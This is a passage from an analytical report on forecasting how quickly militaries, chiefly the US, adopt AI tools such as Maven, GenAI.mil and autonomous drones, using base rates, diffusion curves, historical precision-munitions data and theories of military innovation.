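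The speed of improvement also weakens one of the sceptics' best methods, forecasting from physical limits. O'Hanlon could safely predict that the oceans would not become transparent because the way water absorbs light does not change. No comparable law is known to limit how well software can recognise a vehicle in a clear picture. O'Hanlon expected faster change after 2020 than before, partly because of AI.

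Other parts of the 1990s argument apply to AI almost unchanged. Image-recognition software can't identify a tank that the camera can't see. Enemies adapt, as they do when they jam drones, and sometimes a simpler solution than AI, such as controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable, works better. Like the Gulf War, the air campaign against Iran is limited evidence because the opponent's weak air defences made it an easy test for targeting systems. AI also depends on communications, which improved more slowly than computers between 2000 and 2020. A model that improves every few months helps a commander little if the data reaches it late or not at all.

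The comparison with the Army's Future Combat Systems programme therefore fits some kinds of military AI better than others. It fits generative office assistants and guidance modules on cheap drones poorly, and small drones are a better precedent for the modules. Decision support is in between, since it runs on ordinary computers but depends on sensors and networks. CJADC2, the Pentagon's joint command-and-control plan, is the closest match, because it needs many separate programmes to succeed together. Robotic combat vehicles and aircraft also resemble Future Combat Systems when their designers remove protection on the assumption that the software will make up for it.

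### A fair base rate

Three official promises had both a measurable result and a deadline that has now passed, and none was met on time. The Air Force said it would be possible to find anything on Earth by 2025, the first Future Combat Systems brigade was due by December 2010, and Replicator was to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025.

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which turns zero out of three into one in five, or 20 percent. That is probably still too low, because these are famous cases and people write post-mortems about failures. The sample leaves out the quick command-and-control programme that Plumb and Horowitz describe, because it never had a celebrated promise attached to it.

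O'Hanlon's ratings give a second estimate. Of the ten technologies he expected to advance quickly, three (30 percent) advanced at least as fast as he forecast. He chose them as a sceptic, so enthusiasts would presumably have been right less often. But three of his 29 technologies, about 10 percent, advanced faster than he forecast.

For an official promise about military AI that has a deadline, a reasonable starting estimate is a 65 percent chance that the result is late, partial or cancelled, a 25 percent chance that it roughly matches the promise, and a 10 percent chance that it exceeds it. These numbers come from a handful of cases and should be revised readily as new evidence appears. The odds of success are better for software that runs on computers the users already have, and worse for anything that needs a new vehicle or a radio from another programme. The estimates apply only to promises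 made for a whole force. It is much easier to predict whether at least one unit will be using the technology by the deadline, and usually one will be.

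## Fitting diffusion curves

Base rates help an analyst judge whether an official promise will come true, but not how fast a technology will spread once some units use it. To forecast the speed, forecasters usually fit a curve to past adoption counts and extend it. This works well when most of the spread has already happened. Early on, when a forecast would be most useful, very different curves fit the same counts.

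### Adopters and the S-curve

Successful technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain, so a chart of total users over time looks like a stretched S. The sociologist Everett Rogers gave the best-known explanation in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). One of his main examples was hybrid seed corn in Iowa, where the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross had asked farmers when they first planted it. About 10 percent had planted it after five years, 40 percent after eight and nearly all after thirteen. Salesmen told many farmers about the seed, but neighbours who had planted it did more to persuade them. Few farmers had such a neighbour at first, but almost all did once about half had planted the seed.

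Rogers called the first 2.5 percent of adopters innovators, the next 13.5 percent early adopters, the next 34 percent the early majority, the next 34 percent the late majority, and the last 16 percent laggards. These are percentages of everyone who will eventually adopt, so nobody can place a user in a category without knowing that total. Maven's 100,000th user would be the last of the early majority if the system ends up with 200,000 users, but an early adopter if it ends up with a million.

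### The logistic curve

The simplest formula with this shape is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the number of adopters at time t, or their share of some total. K is the ceiling, where the curve flattens out. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is, t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half of K, and e is about 2.718.

A logistic curve is easier to work with by hand using odds, which are the number who have adopted divided by the number who eventually will but haven't yet. These odds grow by the same factor every year. If 100 headquarters will eventually use a tool and 10 use it now, the odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. If the odds triple each year, the number of headquarters using the tool goes from 10 to 25, 50, 75 and then 90.

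The ceiling is the largest number of people, units or munitions for which the technology will ever be worth using, and it is often far below the total. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts 2007), by a former Pentagon official, compares how parts of the US military adopted guided weapons, which steer themselves to a target. Submarine crews began adopting guided torpedoes before the Second World War ended, because an unguided torpedo had little chance of hitting a submerged submarine that could turn, climb or dive. Tank crews tried guided missiles but went back to the cannon. A modern tank round covers three kilometres in about two seconds, too fast for the target to get out of the way. The ceiling for guided weapons was therefore close to 100 percent for submarine crews and close to zero for tank crews, mostly because tank crews had a good alternative.

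Price can also keep the adoption ceiling low. Tomahawk cruise missiles worked, but they cost nearly $2 million each, while an ordinary bomb with a satellite-guidance kit cost about $33,000. Cruise missiles made up only about 3 percent of the precision weapons used against Iraq in 1991 and about 5 percent in 2003, according to *Presisjonsstyrte våpen i de senere års konflikter* (Malerud and Kalsrud, 2004), a Norwegian defence research study of precision weapons.

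### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model that separates two reasons for adopting:

new adopters per year = (p + q × A/K) × (K − A)

A is again the number who have adopted and K the ceiling, so K − A is the number still to adopt. The coefficient p measures influence from outside the group, such as advertising or an order, and q measures the influence of people who have already adopted. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve, with q as its growth rate.

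Sultan, Farley and Lehmann reviewed many such estimates in 1990 and found averages of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, mostly for consumer goods. With those values, an army in which 1,000 companies will eventually adopt a tool gains 30 adopters in the first year and 40 in the second, and the yearly number peaks at about 110 in the eighth. If the army's leaders order every company to start using the tool and p rises to 0.5, 500 companies adopt in the first year and 345 in the second, so growth is fastest at the beginning.

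GenAI.mil grew fastest at the start. It gained 1.1 million users in its first two months, when Hegseth was telling everyone to log in, and about 600,000 in the next seven and a half. A forecaster who expected an S-curve would have mistaken the first two months for the slow early phase and predicted that growth would speed up sharply.

Both formulas assume that nobody stops using the technology. They therefore suit counts of cumulative users better than counts of weekly users.

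### Precision-guided weapons, 1991 to 2003

The precision-guided share of bombs and missiles used by American aircraft is a good test of the method because the spread of guided weapons was largely complete by 2003. Analysts usually give about 8 percent for the 1991 war with Iraq and 68 percent for the 2003 invasion. The 2003 figure comes from Air Force Magazine (2003), which reported that 19,948 of the 29,199 munitions used by coalition aircraft were guided. Krepinevich, in Issues in Science and Technology, gave 7 percent for 1991, about 30 for the 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, roughly 60 for Afghanistan and 70 for 2003. Malerud and Kalsrud give nearly the same series. Air Force Magazine (2000) put the 1991 share at 9 percent.

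| Campaign | Guided share of munitions | Guided weapons used | Logistic curve through 1991 and 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 7–9% | 17,162 | 8% |
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | About 30% | 6,708 | 42% |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | About 60% | 12,001 | 56–62% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 68–70% | 17,799 | 68% |

The numbers of guided weapons come from Watts's (2006) slides, *Six Decades of Guided Munitions*. His total for 2003 is about 2,100 lower than the magazine's, perhaps because he counted only American weapons. Dividing his total by the magazine's 29,199 weapons of all kinds would give 61 percent, which is not the guided share of any actual force.

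On a logistic curve, the odds of adoption grow by the same factor every year. The share rose from 8 percent in 1991 to 68 percent in 2003, so the odds rose from 8/92, or 0.087, to 68/32, or 2.125. That is about a 24-fold increase in 12 years, or a factor of 1.305 a year. Going from 10 percent to 90 percent raises the odds 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, which takes about 16.5 years at that rate. For 1999, the curve gives odds of 0.73, or a share of 42 percent.

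The recorded share for 1999 was 12 points lower than the estimate. Changing the 1991 starting value to 7 or 9 percent moves the 1999 estimate only to 41 or 43 percent, so the starting value doesn't explain the gap. The assumed ceiling of 100 percent doesn't explain it either, because lowering the ceiling to 80 percent would raise the estimate to 48 percent.

The main reason for the gap was probably that satellite-guided bombs, which later drove the growth, had barely arrived. Unlike laser-guided bombs, they don't need clear air. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, was first used in combat in 1999. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Precision*, stocks were small and only the B-2 bomber could carry it. B-2s dropped 656 satellite-guided bombs in the whole campaign, about a tenth of the guided weapons in Watts's count.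 By 2001 practically every American combat aircraft could carry the kit, and the share in Afghanistan was back on the curve. Poor records may also explain some of the gap, since Watts warns that the 1999 data are the least accurate of the four sets.

The series also leaves out NATO's 1995 bombing of Bosnian Serb forces. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Air Force secretary Sheila Widnall told a conference the following year that over 60 percent of the bombs NATO used were precision-guided. She gave 9 percent for 1991. A logistic curve through her two figures predicts 96 percent for 1999, more than three times the recorded share. Her figures were sound, but the Bosnian campaign was short, and a short campaign can rely on the best weapons without running out of them. The rise from 1991 to 2003 looks smooth partly because of which wars people choose to include.

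The number of guided weapons used rose only slightly between the two wars with Iraq, from 17,162 to 17,799. Their share rose because the use of unguided bombs fell sharply. If 17,162 weapons were 8 percent of the total in 1991, the total was about 215,000, more than seven times the 2003 total. The Air Force had become far more selective, and it needed fewer bombs because more of them hit. Malerud and Kalsrud estimate that each aim point took about four laser-guided bombs in 1991 and only about 1.2 precision weapons in Afghanistan.

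Guided weapons already looked dominant in 1991 by other measures. They accounted for about 84 percent of the money spent on munitions in the air campaign, according to Malerud and Kalsrud. Air Force Magazine reported that laser-guided bombs alone did 75 percent of the damage, though they were only 4.3 percent of the munitions. An analyst who measured adoption by damage done would have placed the Air Force near the top of the S-curve in 1991, when the usual series places it near the bottom.

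### Extending Maven's user count

Maven's adoption curve is unfinished, so a logistic forecast depends on the assumed ceiling. Officials counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. If the ceiling is 200,000, the ratio of users to people yet to adopt rose from 1 to 3 in January to 1 to 1 in September, tripling in eight months. Tripling every eight months for two more years gives 193,000 users in September 2028. If the ceiling is 1 million, the ratio rose from 50 to 950 to 100 to 900, a factor of 2.11, and growth at that rate gives 511,000 users by the same date.

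| Assumed ceiling | January 2027 | September 2027 | September 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 127,000 | 168,000 | 193,000 |
| 500,000 | 136,000 | 229,000 | 370,000 |
| 1 million | 139,000 | 254,000 | 511,000 |
| 3 million (the whole department) | 141,000 | 273,000 | 675,000 |

All four curves pass exactly through both counts, so the counts can't distinguish between them. A new count in January 2027 wouldn't help much, because the highest forecast for that month is only 11 percent above the lowest, and officials round their figures more coarsely than that. By September 2027 the lowest curve will be well below the others.

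Older counts add a little information. Defense Daily reported that the number of users grew fourfold in the year to May 2025, which means it doubled every six months. Palantir claims the same pace for more than two years. CSIS projected that pace forward from the 20,000 users of May 2025 and estimated roughly 80,000 a year later. At that pace, the total would have reached about 127,000 by September 2026, but the official figure for that month implies that the doubling time had lengthened to about eight months.

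On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached, so a lengthening doubling time is a sign the ceiling is near. The lowest curve in the table also fits the past best. Extended backwards, it gives 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 4,200 a year earlier, close to the reported 20,000 and 5,000. The curve with a ceiling of 1 million gives about 24,000 and 8,000.

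The estimated ceiling of 200,000 depends almost entirely on rounding. The counts for May 2025, January 2026 and September 2026 are eight months apart, and only one logistic curve passes through any three such counts. If the counts were exactly 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000, the curve's ceiling would be 200,000. But Harper quotes Mazol as saying "about" 50,000 and "over" 100,000. If the September count was 110,000, the ceiling would be 350,000, and at 120,000 it would be 1.1 million. If September was exactly 100,000 but January was 45,000, it would be 2.5 million.

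A better ceiling is the number of people who could have a reason to use Maven, which is growing. According to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), the software now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting, and Mazol said the Pentagon was spreading it to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau. A ceiling of 200,000 therefore looks low, while 3 million looks far too high for a specialist tool. About 500,000 is a reasonable middle assumption, though it doesn't fit the counts any better than the others do. New users in budget offices would raise the total without making Maven more common in targeting.

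### Where fitted curves go wrong

Wars can temporarily push use far above its normal level. Watts (2013) reports in *The Evolution of Precision Strike* that the US Air Force used nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia between February 1972 and February 1973. Eighteen years later, it used only 8,345 in the war with Iraq, and Watts argues that it had not wholeheartedly embraced guided weapons until that war. A diffusion curve fitted in 1973 would have shown rapid adoption about two decades too early.

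If the war with Iran explains much of Maven's growth since January, the underlying growth was even slower than it appears from the counts, and some of the new users may have stopped using Maven after the air campaign. A count taken a year after the fighting would be much more informative than one taken during it.

Orders cause jumps in adoption figures that have little to do with how useful the software is. According to Vincent, Marine commands have had to give authorised personnel Maven accounts since 1 October. If officials count accounts, the total could rise by tens of thousands in a month, and a logistic curve fitted through that jump would greatly overstate the growth rate. It is safer to treat the order as raising the curve's ceiling, restart the curve from the first count afterwards, and check whether the new account holders are active.

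A new product can also take over an older one's users. Some of Maven's users presumably moved from the older data systems it has replaced, so counting Maven alone overstates how many people have started to analyse data with software, while a chart of one of the older systems would show its use collapsing. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with guided bombs. Laser-guided bombs were just over half of the guided weapons American forces used in the four campaigns, and satellite-guided ones, which barely existed before 1999, were more than a quarter. Curves should follow a task, such as hitting a fixed target or drafting a report, and count every product that does it.

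The number of units using a tool can rise while the amount of work it does falls. Suppose 20 of an army's 100 headquarters use an AI tool for 60 percent of their targets, and a year later 60 of them use it for 15 percent. The number of headquarters using it has tripled, but if all 100 handle the same number of targets, the tool's share of the army's targeting has dropped from 12 percent to 9. In Afghanistan, nearly all American combat aircraft could carry satellite-guided bombs, yet only about 60 percent of the munitions used were guided. Crews' skill also lagged behind their equipment. According to Watts, about half the laser-guided bombs that Navy aircraft dropped on air-defence targets in the first months of the war missed, partly because crews had spent little training time on them.

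A diffusion curve fitted to one country is a poor guide to adoption in another. Watts wrote in 2013 that long-range precision strike was still a virtual American monopoly, nearly two decades after many American observers had presumed it would spread quickly to other countries. It depends on networks that find targets and direct weapons to them almost at once, and he had earlier attributed much of the monopoly to the cost of keeping navigation satellites in orbit. The guided share of American weapons rose from 8 to 68 percent in twelve years, but militaries without their own satellites did not adopt guided weapons as quickly.

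### The hype cycle

People who distrust claims about AI often cite the hype cycle, a chart from the advisory firm Gartner. It shows excitement about a new technology rising to a "peak of inflated expectations", falling into a "trough of disillusionment", then climbing more gently to a "plateau of productivity". The right-hand end looks a little like an S-curve, but according to Gartner the vertical axis plots expectations, while an S-curve plots use. Expectations can fall while use rises, which is roughly what happens when people get used to a tool and stop talking about it.

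Some technologies follow this path, but the evidence that most do is weak. Gerard, a critic writing on a personal blog, says the cycle is "not based on empirical studies" and leaves out technologies that don't fit it. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts and found that only a handful of technologies could be traced through the whole cycle, while many appeared only once. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

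The hype cycle would be a poor forecasting tool even if the evidence for it were stronger. It has no formula or fixed timescale. Above all, a technology in the trough looks the same whether it is about to recover or be abandoned, so someone selling a failing product can always say that recovery is next.

The US Army's Copperhead, the first guided artillery shell, flew toward a laser spot that soldiers had to hold on the target from three to five kilometres away. When everything worked, it was accurate to within centimetres. But it entered service more than three years late, and its unit cost grew by around 550 percent, according to Congressional Budget Office figures that Watts cites. The Army had planned to buy 133,058 shells but stopped at 24,845. Before then, a believer in the hype cycle could have called the delay and rising cost the trough and predicted a recovery.

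## Judging how fast a military can absorb AI

A fitted curve describes how fast a tool has spread so far, but not why two armies that buy it in the same year might end up a decade apart in adopting it. That gap depends largely on how much each army has to change to use the tool, and several researchers have tried to work out how to judge this in advance.

### Cost and upheaval

Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* sets out the best-known theory, adoption-capacity theory. It holds that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on its financial intensity and the organisational capital it demands. Financial intensity is the cost per unit, which is lower when civilian customers share the cost of development. Organisational capital is an organisation's ability to change how it works. A new way of fighting demands a lot of it when it changes what the force sees as its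 main job or threatens the people with the highest status, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

| Cost | Organisational change | What tends to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very few adopt; the rest ally with an adopter or look for a counter | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Rich states adopt and pull ahead | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | New, flexible organisations adopt before established ones | Suicide bombing by armed groups |
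| Low | Low | Most who want it adopt quickly | Military searchlights in the late 19th century |

Horowitz studied three of these examples, and the searchlight is an addition. A *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of his book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, summarises his findings. Al-Qaeda took up suicide bombing, for instance, while older and previously successful groups such as the Provisional IRA did not.

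The aircraft carrier shows how the theory works. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but was also the best in the world at using battleships, so it treated carriers mainly as a base for aircraft that spotted targets for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could be a floating airfield that attacked on its own. Horowitz (2018) adds in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, and that China was only starting to become competent after twenty years of work. Most other countries bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. Counting carriers would have placed Britain among the leaders long after it had fallen behind in using them.

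Gilli and Gilli seriously challenged the theory on one of its own cases, suicide terrorism. In *The spread of military innovations*, they corrected what they saw as flaws in Horowitz's research design and found that the case no longer supported him. They explained adoption by tactical incentives, meaning how badly a group needed a way to hurt a technologically superior enemy. Part of the dispute is over how to measure a group's flexibility. Horowitz used its age, while Gilli and Gilli argued in H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, that its size was a better guide.

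Nobody can measure an army's flexibility directly, so analysts of military AI have to infer it. Earlier changes that had nothing to do with AI are safer evidence than how much AI the army has already adopted, which would make the argument circular. The US Army, for example, took twelve years to replace its fitness test, according to Steckler. An estimate should always consider need as well as capacity, since a force that is losing men to jammed drones has reasons to change that a peacetime headquarters lacks.

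### Inventing, spreading and copying

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the term "innovation fallacy" for the belief that the country that invents a technology will gain most from it. Sweeney also considers spreading a technology more important than inventing it, and lists four things that helped countries do so in past industrial revolutions: training many engineers in the technology, placing them in the fields that would use it, experimenting on real tasks, and passing lessons back to researchers. Analysts can look for evidence of all four. For example, an air force with 200 AI engineers at headquarters and none in its squadrons is probably further from routine use than one with 50 engineers spread across its bases.

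*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity. Both are general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses and need other inventions before they bring large gains. Factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but their full effect on manufacturing productivity did not come until the 1920s.

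Armed forces took just as long to absorb electricity. The French used searchlights against the Prussians besieging Paris in 1870–71, and other countries soon copied them. By 1914 about half of the British battle fleet could fire its guns electrically from one central position. Yet Ding and Dafoe judge that the military transformation was not complete until the Second World War, some seventy years after the first dynamos. An analyst in 1905 would have been right to report that many armies and navies used electricity, but decades early in reporting that it had changed how they fought.

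Ding and Dafoe also argue that a general-purpose technology favours militaries with a strong civilian industry behind them. Russia pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904 but could not keep up with Britain in electrification overall, and its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. To check that Russia wasn't simply bad at adopting new technology, they also examined its record with submarines, a narrower invention of the same period. This is one historical case, and electricity needed power stations, cables and redesigned ships, while much AI runs on computers that armies already own. The case therefore supports the general claim that reorganisation takes longer than first use more strongly than it supports any estimate of how many years reorganisation takes.

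Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become harder to copy because they have grown more complex. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to bring its fighter jets up to American standards, despite globalisation and cyber-espionage. Gilli and Gilli also warned in War on the Rocks that a tiny flaw can cause a modern aircraft to fail or expose it to enemy countermeasures.

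The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI will narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. Horowitz thought in 2018 that it could if military AI stayed close to commercial AI, though he also described a future in which computing costs and secret research kept the leaders ahead. Ding and Dafoe, comparing AI to electricity, reply that acquiring a technology is not the same as putting it to use throughout a military. Gilli and Gilli argue that AI software stops being easy to copy when it has to work inside a complicated weapon.

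Some of this conflict arises because the sources describe different levels of adoption. Horowitz's faster scenario is mostly about acquiring AI, while Ding and Dafoe are writing about the top level. Russia is a good test because its civilian AI industry is much weaker than America's or China's. Steckler reports that Russian drones carry Nvidia processors bought through the grey market, so a weak industry has not kept Russia from putting AI on some small drones. That supports Horowitz on cheap weapons, but it does not show that Russia can spread AI through its headquarters, logistics and air force, where Ding and Dafoe would expect it to lag.

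### Ranking three tools

An office chatbot is cheap for an army because technology companies have already paid to develop it. It also leaves ranks, units and careers unchanged. Both factors suggest that it will spread quickly.

A targeting platform such as Maven costs more, at roughly $2,400 per user if the $240 million planned for its budget line in fiscal 2026 is divided among 100,000 users. In 2018 Horowitz expected Maven to be easy to adopt because software that sorts drone video does an existing job faster and doesn't threaten anyone important. He expected systems that help run a battle to be harder to adopt because they would need new specialists and new paths to promotion. Maven has since moved from sorting video toward helping run battles, so its early pace of adoption may not last.

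Autonomous drones are harder to judge. A guidance module costs only $300, but it is destroyed when the drone explodes. Fitting one to each of the 9,000 drones Ukraine uses daily would cost $2.7 million a day, or almost $1 billion a year, about four times Maven's 2026 budget line. The organisational demand varies even more. A unit that already flies small attack drones has just one more switch to use, but in an air force led by pilots, an aircraft that flies itself threatens the leaders' own profession. Horowitz blames this kind of resistance for the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself.

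The expected order of speed is therefore chatbot, targeting platform, autonomous drones, with guidance modules well ahead of large autonomous aircraft.

| Tool | Cost | Organisational change | US record since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office chatbot | Low | Low | 1.7 million people had tried GenAI.mil within ten months of its launch |
| Targeting platform | Medium | Low at first, then rising | Maven grew from about 5,000 users to over 100,000 in a little over two years |
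| Autonomous drones | Low per module, high per large aircraft | Low to very high | Replicator delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands |

The American record fits this order, and Horowitz deserves some credit for contrasting Maven with more disruptive uses, such as drone swarms, eight years ago. But the table measures how quickly each tool reached people. Maven is probably ahead of the chatbot in depth of use, since Central Command's targeting staff used it routinely through an air campaign, while most people with access to GenAI.mil did not use it every day. Adoption-capacity theory would not have predicted that. The wartime need for targets explains it better, which is Gilli and Gilli's point about incentives.

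### Steckler's eight barriers

An analyst who wants to know what is holding up a particular system needs finer categories than cost and organisational change. Steckler divides the obstacles to military AI into eight categories and considers what would happen to them in a total war against an equal opponent.

| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models that fit on small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
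| Cultural inertia | A commander said that pairing drones with Apaches in Iraq in 2006 raised mission success from 80 to as much as 95 percent, yet the Army kept treating drones as helicopters' assistants | Persists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Under Replicator, one office handled the Switchblade's airframe and another its munition | Falls quickly |
| Political obstacles | Congressional committees have repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Among the first to fall |
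| Industrial limits | US weapons may not use many cheap Chinese parts, which one manufacturer says makes drones 100 times more expensive to build | Largely remains |
| Testing | The Navy's Fire Scout drone helicopter flew a year after its 2012 contract but did not get clearance for operations until 2019 | Shortens, down to a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration into units | Ukraine's first F-16s arrived 15 months after the United States agreed to send them, and pilots needed several more months to fly them consistently | Remains |
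| Human oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Loosens, but commanders keep the decision |

Ukraine is the best evidence for the last column. It cut the time for testing and approving a new drone from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and a soldier told Steckler that his unit stops using anything that fails. This works because the drones are cheap. The F-16s took well over a year to have much effect, even though the aircraft was proven and Ukraine was fighting for its survival. A forecaster who expects a major war should therefore raise the estimate for cheap, simple systems a lot and the estimate for complicated ones only a little.

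Smaller wars lower the barriers to adopting AI much less than major wars do. Steckler expects those barriers to stay high in a limited war, and events in 2026 have so far fit this. The United States fought Iran that year, and the Pentagon still missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

Steckler did a case study of autonomous drones, drawing on his service as an Army aviator and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities. This method is good for identifying kinds of obstacles, but it can't show how much delay each one causes. He chose examples to illustrate barriers, so the paper includes many more programmes that stalled than ones that went smoothly. Some of the people he interviewed also sell drones and would benefit from looser rules. His categories of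 obstacles overlap, as he acknowledges. The Switchblade's troubles appear under bureaucracy, industry and testing, so adding up the delay under each heading would count the same months several times.

He also chose drones because they are among the hardest cases. He accepts that problems such as navigation and mass production may not carry over to software, and that oversight of tools that don't kill will be much lighter. For a chatbot, the only industrial barrier is computing capacity, and the main obstacle is whether staff trust the answers. An analyst can cross out whichever of the eight headings don't apply and ask which of the rest will take longest, since the slowest barrier usually determines when adoption happens.

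### Signs that use is taking hold

Barriers help predict adoption, but other evidence shows whether it is already happening. The easiest to find is a standard training course. In February 2026 the U.S. Army held a week of training for instructors on Maven, and its Mission Command Center of Excellence was developing an eight-hour practical course for soldiers who will operate it. The Army's staff college planned to add Maven to its core curriculum. Zachary Rolf, an official there, said the reason was "system parity", meaning that graduates should know the systems that units use. His explanation is better evidence of adoption than the course itself, because it suggests the schools were catching up with the units. The soldiers' course and the curriculum change were still plans, and the number of soldiers who complete the course each year would be better evidence than the announcement.

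The Maven course takes only eight hours, whereas soldiers in Ukraine told Steckler that a pilot of a small attack drone needs about three months to become minimally effective. The short course helps speed adoption, since a busy headquarters can spare people for a day, but it could make them careless. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a podcast interview, Horowitz described a study he had done with Lauren Kahn. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and people who knew more judged it better. A one-day course could easily move officers from distrusting AI to trusting it too much, so an analyst who sees rising use should not assume that officers are using it well.

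Doctrine, the written guidance on how a force fights, is slower to appear and harder to produce for show. Replicator supplied units with drones but no doctrine for using them. Kane and Chaudhry explain that American targeting doctrine already requires staff to identify a target positively, weigh the likely harm to civilians and get a legal review. A new edition with instructions for checking targets proposed by software would be strong evidence of routine use, because its writers would need experience to draw on.

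Dedicated posts show whether a force is willing to assign people to AI work. The Army has created careers for AI officers and robotics technicians. Steckler expects the graduate-level requirements to leave it with too few of these officers, and the technicians will not serve below brigade level, so a battalion commander may never have one. Promotions matter even more than posts, and graduates of the Army's AI scholar programme have had worse promotion results than the Army as a whole, which ambitious officers will notice. If those results rise above the Army average, that will be a better sign of change than another AI strategy.

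Retiring the old system is the most convincing sign of adoption, because staff can no longer go back to it. In Defense One's account, Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems but named none of them, and "replaced" might mean that people prefer Maven while the old software keeps running. The Army's account is easier to verify because it names the Command Post Computing Environment as one of the older systems whose tasks Maven is meant to automate. An analyst can check whether the Army still teaches that system and runs it beside Maven in exercises.

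Independent testing affects whether a military will keep using an AI tool after it fails. A commander who has seen test results can treat one bad identification as an expected error, while one who has only the seller's word may stop using the software. A lack of testing doesn't mean that a tool is unused, since the United States used Maven throughout the Iran campaign without publishing a current accuracy figure. The Pentagon has gone backwards on testing. In May 2025 it cut the staff of its operational testing office by roughly half according to Kane and Chaudhry, or by nearly 74 percent according to Steckler. The difference may depend on whether contractors count as staff. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

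### Whether the theories are too pessimistic

There is a good argument that militaries can now absorb AI faster than these theories suggest. Horowitz wrote his book before armies could rent the same software as everyone else, and the Pentagon has since removed many of the approvals that Steckler describes. Its January 2026 strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any testing, contracting or hiring rule that isn't set by law, and ordered the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. In May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply such models to its most secret networks from one to eight. Stanley said choosing a vendor now sometimes takes days instead of months.

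Hardware adoption has sped up as well. The small American firm SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. Horowitz now stresses speed too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he said that AI, widely available guidance technology and commercial manufacturing had brought an era of "precise mass", available to essentially any country. This departs little from his theory, which always held that cheap technology with civilian buyers spreads quickly.

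Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old rules had to go, but argue that waiving rules doesn't fix a shortage of people, computers or data. Getting an engineer a security clearance takes most of a year. In a mid-2026 survey of defence decision-makers, none reported getting a system approved for a military network in under six months. If a company releases a new model every four months, a force that needs a year for approval will be three releases behind. Even on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's showpiece, at least six months passed between the announcement of a partnership with OpenAI and the arrival of ChatGPT. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution on AI, but the missed deadlines and approval times don't depend on that view.

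The optimists are right about access. Forecasts based on how long the Pentagon used to take to buy software would have badly underestimated GenAI.mil, and they would probably underestimate the next chatbot too. There is much weaker evidence that militaries are reorganising faster. Stanley says that the most successful organisations have changed how they operate, and that commanders who once waited hours for satellite images now get them in minutes with targets already marked. Faster images alone would fit the old pattern of replacing a factory's steam engine without reorganising the factory. The theories would look too pessimistic if, by the end of 2028, several American divisions had permanently cut their targeting staffs, stopped training in the old method and kept both changes under a new commander.

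## Turning the evidence into a forecast

An analyst who has read the user counts, budgets, battlefield reports and training plans still has to combine them into one probability. That means starting from how often similar efforts have succeeded, judging how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and wording the question so that somebody can later check the answer.

### Twelve indicators, ranked

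An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely if adoption is at a given level than if it is not. Leading indicators appear before routine use begins, and lagging ones appear after it has begun. The table starts with the indicators that are hardest to produce without real use. This order is a judgment and would vary by country. Tenders should rank higher for China, for example, because so little else is public.

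| Rank | Indicator | What it shows | Highest level it supports | Leads or lags | How people fake or misread it | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Units give up the old system or method | Staff can no longer go back | Built into how units fight | Lags | The old tool keeps running, or the new one contains no AI | Disposal notices, staffing tables, budget lines that end |
| 2 | Share of work done with the tool | How far the force depends on it | Routinely used | Lags | "AI-assisted" can mean one minor step | Testimony, after-action reports, launch and strike totals |
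| 3 | The same people use it for months outside exercises | Users find it worth the effort | Routinely used | Moves with use | Commanders order people to log in | Usage logs in official statements and audits |
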